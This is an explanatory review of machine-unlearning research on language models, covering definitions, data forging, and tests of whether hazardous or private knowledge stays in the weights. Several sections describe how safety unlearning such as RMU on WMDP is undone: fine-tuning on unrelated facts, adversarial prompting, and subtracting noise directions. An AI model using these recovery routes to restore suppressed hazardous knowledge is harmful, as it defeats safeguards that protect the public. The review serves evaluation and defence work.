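Yoon and colleagues argue that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They sort the other work that goes by the name into five groups according to its aim:

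- making particular outputs less probable;
- scrambling a model's internal representations so that its answers on a topic become unreliable, as in the method published with WMDP;
- editing what a model asserts, which is where they put Eldan and Russinovich's work on Harry Potter;
- training a model to refuse or to say that it doesn't know;
- filters and other controls that leave the weights alone.

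They think all of these can be worthwhile, but they object that researchers often motivate a method by the need to delete data and then test only whether the model stops giving certain answers. Some later papers use TOFU without its retrained reference, so they can check whether the model stops giving the answers but not whether it matches a model that never saw the data. WMDP has no retrained reference, so in their view it measures the suppression of a capability.

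Their best argument concerns what they call derived capabilities, which are skills a model gained from the forget set that extend beyond the examples in it. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematics solutions written by a rival's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. When the rival objects, the developer trains the model to refuse those problems. It now fails every question in the forget set, so it looks as if it has unlearned them, but the developer has kept the improvement that made the solutions worth taking.

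Comparison with a model retrained without the solutions would show this. If the retrained model solves half of a fresh set of problems and the original solves 70 percent, the unlearned model should solve about half. A developer may have a good commercial reason to keep the extra 20 points, but doing so would leave some of the data's influence in place. If the retrained model also solves 70 percent, the skill did not depend on the stolen solutions, and the unlearned model should keep it.

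The same point applies to poisoned data, although no commercial temptation is involved. An attacker can plant examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Removing the influence of those examples means that the phrase no longer triggers the misbehavior, whether or not the model can recite them. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which existing unlearning methods often failed to achieve this.

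Researchers will probably not give up the broader use of the word, and Yoon and colleagues accept that qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" could serve the same purpose if each had its own standard of evidence. Their more important point is that a claim to have removed data's influence is meaningless without a reference for comparison. If retraining is too expensive, they would accept a substitute, such as a smaller model trained without the data or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them, as long as researchers say which substitute they used.

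### Which retrained model?

The definition allows for randomness in training because it compares distributions. But it also assumes a fixed training procedure that can be repeated, and developers train modern language models in stages, with different data in each. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the order of these stages makes a whole class of unlearning methods fail.

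Local methods use only the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, in which the developer runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights at each step to make the examples in the forget set less probable. Local methods are popular because they take little compute, but they don't account for how the model was trained.

Yu and colleagues first prove a result about linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A, then apply gradient ascent to both with the same forget set. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set, the step size and the initial difference between the models. If ρ were 0.1, fifty steps would multiply this lower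 bound by almost 14,000. Two models whose predictions differ this much cannot both be close to the same retrained reference.

The two models arguably need different references, each retrained on A and B in the same order as the model it is compared with. The theorem still holds in that case if gradient ascent runs for long enough. The two references stay a fixed distance apart while the two unlearned models separate without limit, so at least one model must move away from its own reference. But long runs of gradient ascent wreck language models anyway, so the first few steps matter more.

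Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then had each model unlearn it. They chose refusals because they were a convenient forget set, not because anyone should want to remove them. The models diverged within a few steps of unlearning. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first in training and by 2.9 when it came last. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

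Training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other phrasings of the same answer. In a further experiment, the researchers taught a model two phrasings of each unsafe answer and made it unlearn one. Only that phrasing became less probable with four of the six training orders they tried, while both did with the other two.

These experiments show that the success of local methods depends on something those methods ignore. They do not show that every local method always misses its target, because they did not measure how far each model ended up from a retrained one. Yu and colleagues conclude that retrain equivalence is an ill-posed target for local methods, but their conclusion excludes methods that use the retain set or come with formal guarantees. The result is therefore a problem for methods that use little compute more than for the definition. A developer with full records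 can still define the reference as the model that the same stages, in the same order, would have produced without the forget set. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually lacks the records to do this.

### The same weights from different data

Suppose a company says it has retrained its model without a woman's data. Thudi and colleagues argue that she cannot check this by examining the weights, because training with or without her data can produce the same weights.

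Their argument depends on how training works. At each step, the algorithm works out how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Different batches can have nearly the same average, just as two large groups of people can have nearly the same average height without sharing any members. So for each batch that contained the woman's data, the company can look for another batch, without her data, that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. Without changing the model, it can then produce a training record in which her data never appear and every step can be verified to within a small error. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

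They prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow, because the averages of larger batches vary less. They also tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, drawing many random batches without the unwanted example and keeping the best match. With batches of 1,000, the substitute reproduced the original change in the weights with an absolute error of about 0.000001. Even when they could draw on just a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001.

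An auditor checking such a record has to tolerate some error, because repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this normal error and found that the errors from existing forging methods are often several orders of magnitude larger, so an informed auditor would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, randomly sampled data are vanishingly unlikely to make a good forgery, but this doesn't rule out data that a dishonest company has engineered for the purpose. A better reason for confidence is that engineering a perfect match seems to be hard. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid examples that give exactly the same change to the weights may be computationally infeasible even for simple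 models.

Forging refutes the crude idea that a model has unlearned its data if training on the remaining data could have produced its weights. Even if forging worked perfectly, it would not refute the definition given by Yoon and colleagues, which concerns the distribution of models that a procedure produces rather than a single model's weights. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could also imitate the distribution by choosing batches from the remaining data in a contrived way. But the reference is what the developer's ordinary training would produce, and that training does not choose its batches to imitate an earlier run. Thudi and colleagues themselves reach a similar position, concluding that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm and that outsiders need to audit whether the company really used it.

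Two models with identical weights behave identically. If one company trained on the woman's data and another did not, but both ended up with the same weights, she has a complaint against only the first company. But a publisher worried about lyrics, or a government worried about weapons, has no reason to treat the two models differently.

### When other documents teach the same thing

Maini and colleagues invented their authors so that each fact would have a single source, but real facts rarely have only one. If a newspaper withdraws permission to use its report of an election, a model retrained without the report will still name the winner correctly, because hundreds of other documents include the result. Unlearning will seem to have failed to someone who expected the model to forget it.

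Yoon and colleagues answer that it has succeeded, which seems right when the request comes from the newspaper. The newspaper could ask the developer to stop using its article, but it had no claim on the election result, which the developer may still let the model learn from the other sources. Making the model refuse to name the winner would be a mistake, even as a precaution, because the retrained model would name the winner. If the requester wants the fact itself to disappear, the forget set should have included every document that states it, and even that may not be enough if the model can infer the fact from the remaining data.

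Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, propose a version of the definition for facts with several sources. The target is the retrained model's probability for each possible answer to a given prompt, which they call the retain-only predictive posterior. They point out that most methods aim for other targets, such as a refusal, equal probabilities for all answers, or a very low probability for the original answer. Each of these is correct only if the retrained model behaves that way.

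Suppose the retrained model would give the election winner's name a probability of 0.6, and an unlearning method lowers it to 0.01. The resulting model then differs from the retrained one by at least 0.59, however closely they match on other answers. Suppressing only the newspaper's exact wording avoids this error, but the model's paraphrases can then reveal what only the newspaper had reported.

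Their alternative is to estimate how much the forget set contributed to each answer and subtract that amount:

log P(answer, retrained) = log P(answer, original) − contribution of the forget set

If the original model gives the winner's name, which was widely reported, a probability of 0.9 and the retrained model would give it 0.6, the contribution is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4. For a detail that appeared only in the withdrawn report, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.05, a much larger contribution of about 2.9.

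Nobody knows the true contributions without retraining, so Cong and colleagues estimate them with two small assistant models. They train one on the forget set plus similar material from the retain set, and the other on the similar material alone. When the main model produces an answer, their method subtracts the first assistant's scores from the main model's and adds the second's. The method had the best overall score in five of six main TOFU settings. On questions that mixed forgotten and retained material, it leaked 22 percent less than a similar earlier method.

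This is a better account than refusal of how an unlearned model should respond. But the method leaves the original weights untouched, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could leave out the correction. It also exposes an ambiguity in Yoon and colleagues' position. They allow researchers to measure the distance to the retrained reference by behaviour, and by that measure a perfect correction would count as unlearning. But they also class interventions of this type as filters, because the weights still hold what the model learned in training.

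### Mickey Mouse without the licence

Bogen and colleagues use CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, to show that even a perfect match with a retrained reference might not satisfy a copyright owner. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but they included people's own photographs, some apparently from visits to Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model produces something that looks a good deal like Mickey Mouse.

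CommonCanvas is in effect the retrained reference that Disney might demand from another company. Yet a court could find CommonCanvas's picture substantially similar to Disney's character, and infringement depends on that similarity.

The developer could enlarge the forget set to include the holiday photographs, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. A forget set limited to official pictures leaves out pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while one broad enough to be safe might have to cover comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The definition doesn't help the developer choose, because it applies only once the forget set has been fixed.

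Defenders of the definition can say that it was never about outputs, and that a company that wants its model to stop drawing Mickey Mouse should suppress the drawings. That seems correct, but it means that matching the reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to resolve this kind of complaint.

The reference might also be used in court as evidence of what caused an infringing picture. A company might argue that its model would have drawn the same mouse without Disney's images, so it did not copy them. Bogen and colleagues think this argument is tempting but wrong, because copies and imitations of the originals may remain in the data and teach the model to draw the same mouse. They are nearly as sceptical of the opposite argument, that if the retrained model draws a different picture, this proves copying. Because training is random, two models trained on the same data may draw different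 mice.

### A dangerous ability has no list of documents

The definition fits hazardous knowledge worst. A few items are easy to specify, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But they note that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry course. Removing all school chemistry would be absurd, and no smaller set of documents is obviously the right one to remove.

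Yoon and colleagues take this as a reason to call the task something else. They are right that facts about the training data can't settle whether a model should withhold only step-by-step instructions for a bomb or also the chemistry behind them, because that is a policy decision. But their answer gives a developer who is worried about weapons no definition of success.

The developer could simply stipulate a forget set. Suppose the set contains 500 virology papers, and a model retrained without them still answers 60 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, because textbooks and other papers contain much of the same information. An unlearning method that lowers the original model's score to 25 percent, the score for guessing, fails by the classical definition. To match the retrained model, the unlearned model would have to keep answering questions that the developer wanted it to fail.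 The developer wants to know whether the weights contain the dangerous information at all, whichever documents it came from, and a comparison with the retrained model cannot establish that.

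## How can we tell whether information is still in the weights?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights alone. They count the answer to a question as removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same had the answer been different, apart from random variation between training runs.

### Counting the bits that remain

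Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948. In an imagined second world, it was founded in 1949 and every book gives that year. Developers in each world train a model and then try to make it unlearn the date. If the unlearning worked, an examiner given one of the two models could not tell from its weights which world it came from. A careful enough examiner could tell if the developers had only taught the model to change the subject.

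Deeb and Roger express this through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

To see what a value above zero means, suppose a fair coin decides which world the examiner's model comes from. Before looking at the weights, the examiner lacks exactly one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. After studying them, the examiner names the right year 90 percent of the time. The uncertainty that remains is at most H(0.1), where

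H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so

I(U(θ); Y) ≥ 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

The weights therefore hold at least 0.53 of the one bit, and a better examiner might show that they hold more. An examiner who was right 60 percent of the time would establish only that they hold at least 0.03 bits, and one who was right half the time would not establish whether they hold any.

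An examiner who was wrong 90 percent of the time would also establish 0.53 bits of information, because anyone could reverse the answers. So a developer can't remove the date by training the model to consistently answer 1949.

Unlike the classical definition, this one does not count a fact as removed if the model still holds it from another source.

The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Any person or competent model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out implausible founding dates without knowing the real one. The definition is also stricter than safety requires, because it counts information that nobody will ever manage to extract. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient, but they prefer removal because researchers have tended to overestimate how well models resist attack.

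### Facts in two piles

We can't observe what a model's weights would have been if a founding date had been different, or compute mutual information over billions of weights. Deeb and Roger instead estimate the mutual information from the model's accuracy on many questions, after giving an attacker some help.

In one test, researchers start with unrelated facts that the model has learned, chosen so that someone who knew all but one of them could not work out the last. They randomly split these facts into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone and test it on V.

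Suppose T, the set of facts we retrain the model on, contains the year the Titanic sank, and V, the set we test it on, contains the year the WHO was founded. Retraining on the Titanic date can't teach the model the WHO date. But if unlearning only made the model tend to get dates wrong, retraining on some correct dates may remove that tendency for all of them. Any dates in V that come back must then have been in the weights throughout. Splitting the facts this way avoids the electro-fink problem, in which a test creates the thing it is meant to detect.

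The right way to check that the facts in T and V are unrelated is to do the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned either set. If its accuracy on V rises, T contains information about V. Deeb and Roger ran this control on a set of invented people with randomly chosen birth years. Their highest accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25 percent. Luck probably accounts for some of the difference, since this was the best of their results. The control is much harder to run for real facts, because any capable model has been trained on text about the twentieth century. For real facts, the test therefore relies on choosing questions that are unrelated. Deeb and Roger used a filtered version of WMDP, for instance, because some of the original questions drew on the same information and others tested skills.

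### What came back in 2024

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The datasets were the birthdays, the filtered WMDP questions, twentieth-century events with their years, and a set drawn from MMLU, a general-knowledge test made up largely of exam questions. For each dataset, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods:

- gradient ascent on the forget set, combined with ordinary training on the retain set;
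- RMU, the method published with WMDP, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set and tries to preserve it elsewhere;
- training on incorrect answers.

They set the strength of each unlearning method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 percent. They also applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by making the model forget only one wording.

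They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

The original model gets the same training so that any benefit from practising multiple-choice questions affects both sides of the ratio. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every unlearning method.

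The ratio somewhat exaggerates how much survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70 percent, a model that had lost everything would still score 25 percent by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent. That is 37 of the possible 45 points above guessing, or 81 percent, so most of the information was still there on either calculation.

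Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the set of years until accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy on V after retraining was still high, so the need to protect other abilities was not what kept RMU from removing the dates.

The researchers also tried the test on a model in which they knew the information was hidden. A language model processes text in a series of layers. They taught the model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which left what the first half had learned intact. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 percent, and training on T quickly raised it back to 83 percent.

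The birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment. The recovery rate was below 35 percent with gradient ascent and with incorrect answers. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the unlearned models must have answered fewer than 35 percent of the questions correctly, close to the 31.2 percent for the model that had never seen the birthdays. These two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned in fine-tuning, though RMU did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of fine-tuned information.

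*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that handle both images and text. Knowledge of invented people and landmarks, learned through fine-tuning, collapsed during the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge of real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly. The experiment measured how quickly answers disappeared, not whether they could be recovered, but it also suggests that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. This difference is a serious problem for TOFU, because models know its invented authors only through fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on TOFU may still fail on a phone number that a model learned in pretraining.

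### Why unrelated facts help

The test works only if fine-tuning on T carries over to V, and it is not obvious why it should. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, suggest that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors, then tried to revive those authors' full names by fine-tuning it either on other facts about them, such as their birthplaces, or on questions asking for different authors' full names. The name questions worked better with all three unlearning methods they tried. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts revived no names, while the name questions brought some back after a few updates.

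Another experiment used a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Fine-tuning it on "Lorem ipsum", the Latin filler that designers use in place of real text, brought its answers about as close to the original model's as fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter did. Since the filler contains nothing about Harry Potter, this suggests the information was still in the weights. But the experiment measured overlap in wording with the original answers, which might also rise as a damaged model regains the ability to write normal sentences. The experiment with names is better evidence because it counted only exact full names.

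If this explanation is right, much apparent unlearning is a learned tendency not to complete a particular type of sentence. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set in varied forms before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

### Later methods do better

The 88 percent figure is for methods available in 2024. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* and other later work used the same test on new methods, some of which score much better.

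*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes Deeb and Roger's result to the 5 percent loss they allowed. In its experiments, unlearning lasted if it took place before the model began to lose other abilities, but fine-tuning usually reversed any that took place later. The threshold could be as low as a 0.1 percent loss. This is compatible with Deeb and Roger's finding that harsher unlearning did not help, because they had tried allowing losses above 5 percent but not below it.

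Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They compared older methods with combinations that include CIR and a technique of their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on T, for RMU and for the combination with the lowest accuracy after that training.

| Facts | Original model | RMU: before → after | Newer combination: before → after |
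|---|---|---|---|
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

RMU failed again, especially on the years. The newer combination left the model close to guessing, and its MMLU score fell only from 65.1 to about 64. Judging by this test, unlearning improved a great deal in two years.

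This may not be removal. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss information if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on T would then not help the model recover V. The technique that Xiao and colleagues added might hide facts in this way, because it steers changes away from patterns of internal activity that many facts share, which retraining on a few facts easily restores, and towards patterns more specific to each fact. Their results are consistent with either removing the facts or hiding them one at a time. They did not test whether clever prompts could bring the facts back.

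### How quickly a model relearns

An older approach is to fine-tune the model on the forgotten material itself and measure how long it takes to recover, much as Ebbinghaus measured the savings in time when relearning something. Deeb and Roger object that without a reliable baseline, nobody can say whether 50 steps of training is fast or slow. Methods that only make a model slow to train could also score well on this test.

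*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the forgotten subject undid unlearning more than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as school arithmetic. This result is hard to interpret because training on a subject teaches it, so the same difference would appear even if the unlearning had been perfect.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) supplies the missing baseline, a model whose developers had strictly filtered the unwanted material out of its training data. They fine-tuned this model, and another that had unlearned the material through RMU, on a half-and-half mixture of unwanted and ordinary text. The RMU model was back at the level of an unfiltered model within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens. By Ebbinghaus's formula the savings are at least

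(350 − 50) ÷ 350 ≈ 86 percent

So RMU had left in place most of what made the subject quick to learn. This agrees with the T and V test, although the two experiments measure different things.

Comparison with a never-trained model is just as necessary when an attack doesn't openly teach the material. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied a recovery procedure to image classifiers that had been trained without one of ten classes. The classifiers initially got no images of the missing class right, but in one set of experiments the procedure raised their accuracy on it to between 12 and 54 percent, depending on the class. Recovering 40 percent accuracy from an unlearned classifier would therefore be little evidence that the information was still in the weights, unless a classifier that had never seen the class did much worse after the same procedure.

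TOFU has the same weakness. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), its invented authors are similar enough that fine-tuning a model on the ones it should keep may teach it something about the ones it should forget, even if the model was never trained on the second group.

### Asking more cleverly

Attackers often cannot retrain a model and have to rely on prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much prompts alone can recover. They taught Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion weights, about the fictional authors in TOFU and then applied four methods for unlearning two of them. All four methods did fairly well on forget quality, which measures how closely the result resembles a retrained model, with scores from 0.765 to 0.999.

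A second language model then wrote questions designed to draw out the supposedly forgotten facts, and revised those that failed. It used eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and requests to complete a text. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed. The unlearned models leaked information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of responses, depending on the method, compared with 87.5 percent for the model before unlearning. The method with a forget quality of 0.999 produced a model that leaked information in 74.7 percent of responses.

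These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from one small model and 40 questions about two invented people. Gupta and colleagues also counted a response as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. In one of those, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739.

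Gupta and colleagues report no result on the same questions for a model never trained on the forgotten data. Forget quality involves a comparison with such a model, but the leakage figures do not. Such a model would probably have scored well above zero on leakage. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured how surprising TOFU's correct answers were to a model that had never seen the relevant authors. The surprise was between 0.5 and 2 nats, a unit of log-probability in which a lower number means the model gave the answer a higher probability. For new questions about facts that no model had learned, it was about 8 nats. The model could partly infer TOFU's answers from the style of the other answers.

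Gupta and colleagues' example of leakage has this problem. Their prompt got the model to output Kuwait City as an author's birthplace, but the author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so anyone might have guessed the city from the name.

Other responses are stronger evidence. One model stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Another reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how a second author's parents had influenced his style. Nobody would guess that sentence, so the study shows that information survived a method with high forget quality, but not how much of the 73 to 84 percent was memory and how much was guesswork or lenient marking.

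### Why failure to recover proves less than success

A successful recovery, checked against a never-trained model, shows that the information was in the weights, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was absent. As in the calculation about the WHO, each examiner's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, because another examiner might read the same weights better.

A failed attack can be misleading, as tests on Zephyr, a small open-weight model, show. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, applied RMU to Zephyr and released the result. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) attacked this version with several kinds of adversarial prompt. The original Zephyr answers 65.9 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The released version answers 31.7 percent, and their best attack raised that to only 36.4 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the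 same attacks raised accuracy from 25 to 28 percent after RMU, but from 26 to 60 percent after another method, SimNPO. However, Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the released Zephyr's lost accuracy on V by fine-tuning it using T, so the attack results don't show that RMU removes information while SimNPO only hides it.

Even a successful attack can mislead if the attacker supplies the answer. Diamant and colleagues abandoned one automated technique because the prompts it generated kept including clues. In the earlier example, the examiner has to recover the date from the weights without supplying it.

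Yang and Yeung showed that question-based tests can report successful unlearning when a model still has the knowledge. They taught small models some invented facts, then subtracted a fixed amount from the score of each word in the correct answers, which left the knowledge untouched. In 12 of 45 cases, the model passed all their question-based tests, including a comparison with a model that had never seen the facts. They point out that a little retraining would have immediately revealed that the knowledge was still there.

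Retraining is a more powerful attack than prompting, but it can fail too. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its creators had modified to resist fine-tuning. They had to try many more training settings than usual to recover as much information as they could get from the unmodified model. Someone with less patience or computing power might have stopped earlier and concluded that the information was gone.

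How much a failure is worth depends on how often the attack would have succeeded if the information had been there. Suppose the odds are even at first that a method removes the information or hides it, and that a certain attack exposes 80 percent of methods that hide it. If the attack fails, the probability that the information is still there drops from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

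If the attack exposes only 20 percent of such methods, the probability drops to 44 percent. Deeb and Roger's experiment with deliberately hidden birthdays is therefore valuable, because it shows that their attack can find at least one kind of hidden information. But nobody knows the attack's success rate against a method invented after it, especially one whose designers used the attack to choose between versions.

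Dangerous skills are harder to test for than facts. The T and V test needs facts that are independent of each other, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it can't assess an ability such as programming, where learning one half helps with the other. Relearning speed can be measured for a skill, but only against a comparable model that never acquired it. If a model picks up the skill from a large part of its training data, producing that comparable model requires the second training run that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

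## What do unlearning methods change inside a model?

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number calculated from the model's predictions. In ordinary training, the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word, while in unlearning it falls as the model gets worse at something. The loss doesn't determine which weights change, so a model that has lost a fact can have the same loss as one that still has it but no longer states it.

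### Four ways of training a model to forget

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of everything in the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, so the loss has two parts:

loss = average log P(forget text) − λ × average log P(retain text)

P is the probability the model gives to a text, and λ is a positive number the developer chooses. The first part falls as the forget text becomes less probable. The second part, which is the only protection for the model's other abilities, falls as the retain text becomes more probable.

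Gradient ascent ruins the model if nobody stops the training in time. It lowers the log-probability of the text to be forgotten, which has no minimum, so training never finishes. Cutting a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten million lowers its logarithm by 2.3, as much as cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on words that are already unlikely. In ordinary training, the push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability, so the push fades as the model learns the word. Gradient ascent keeps the formula and reverses the direction, so a word that the model still predicts with 99 percent probability gets a push of 0.01, while a word that has already fallen to 1 percent gets a push of 0.99.

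Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation, or NPO, in 2024 to fix this. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only rejected answers, which are the ones in the forget set. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

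loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number, often 0.1. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The strength of the push on each answer, compared with gradient ascent, is

2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the strength is also 1 and the two methods are identical. If an answer has twenty words and each has become ten times less probable, then r is 10⁻²⁰, r^β is 0.01, and the push is about 2 percent as strong as in gradient ascent. An answer that the model has not begun to forget still gets the full push. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simplified model that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO too. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

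Both methods tell a model what not to write and leave open what it should write in its place. Eldan and Russinovich supplied a replacement in their Harry Potter experiment. They needed to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict, and they did it in two ways. For one, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to talk about Hogwarts. Any word whose score rose in this reinforced copy was probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered that word's score:

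generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

After "Harry Potter studies", for instance, the score for "magic" should be higher in the reinforced copy, so the formula lowers it. The score for "the" should not be higher, so the formula leaves it unchanged, and "the" becomes more probable because the score for "magic" has dropped.

For the other estimate, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and suggested ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". Eldan and Russinovich put the substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's predictions. They then fine-tuned the model to make these generic predictions when it read the real text. This training has a natural end because the loss reaches its minimum when the model's predictions match the generic ones.

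The fourth method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which works on the model's internal activity. Zephyr, the model that Li and colleagues altered with it, turns each piece of text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of its 32 layers reads the list and adds something to it, and the model chooses its next word from the final total. The numbers at any stage are called activations. RMU picks an early layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. Its loss is

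loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖² on forget text + α × ‖a′ − a‖² on retain text

Here a′ is the activations at that layer in the model under training, and a is those in the original model. The number c is large, α is the weight of the second part, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list. The first part is zero when every hazardous passage produces the same large, meaningless activations, and the second is zero when ordinary text produces exactly the same activations as in the original model.

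RMU needs only passages of text, with no questions or answers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that WMDP comes with text collections to forget and to retain for both biology and cybersecurity. The loss does not specify what the model should say about a virus. The model answers badly because its later layers receive the same meaningless input whatever the question was.

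### Noise in place of a signal

In the summer of 2024, two researchers spent a few days comparing the original Zephyr with the version that Li and colleagues had released after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were similar up to the eighth layer, then diverged sharply, becoming much larger in the RMU version. RMU's loss rewards this change, and the researchers wanted to know whether RMU had made any others.

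RMU had used separate random directions for biology and cybersecurity. The researchers estimated each direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over hazardous prompts in that subject. They then tested the RMU version of Zephyr on WMDP with both directions subtracted. It regained about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost on biology (about 24 of roughly 34 points) and 45 percent of what it had lost on cybersecurity.

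Subtracting the noise restored the model's fluency more fully than its knowledge. When prompted for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original Zephyr named one, while the RMU version produced the word "The" and a long run of blank lines. With the noise subtracted, the RMU version replied in fluent English that no such mutation was known.

So noise explains a large part of RMU's effect, but not all of it. The researchers guess that the rest comes from losing what certain neurons, the small units within each layer, used to contribute on hazardous text. In this explanation, RMU makes those neurons add noise to the activations instead of something useful. The researchers' first attempts to check this were inconclusive. If they are right, RMU does erase something, but enough knowledge must have survived elsewhere in the weights for Deeb and Roger to later recover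 most of the lost accuracy in the same released model by fine-tuning it on other facts.

### Hidden switches and blocked exits

Shone and Dunlap (2026) extended this kind of examination to many more methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They compared the neurons of public models that had been through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with those of the original models, and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

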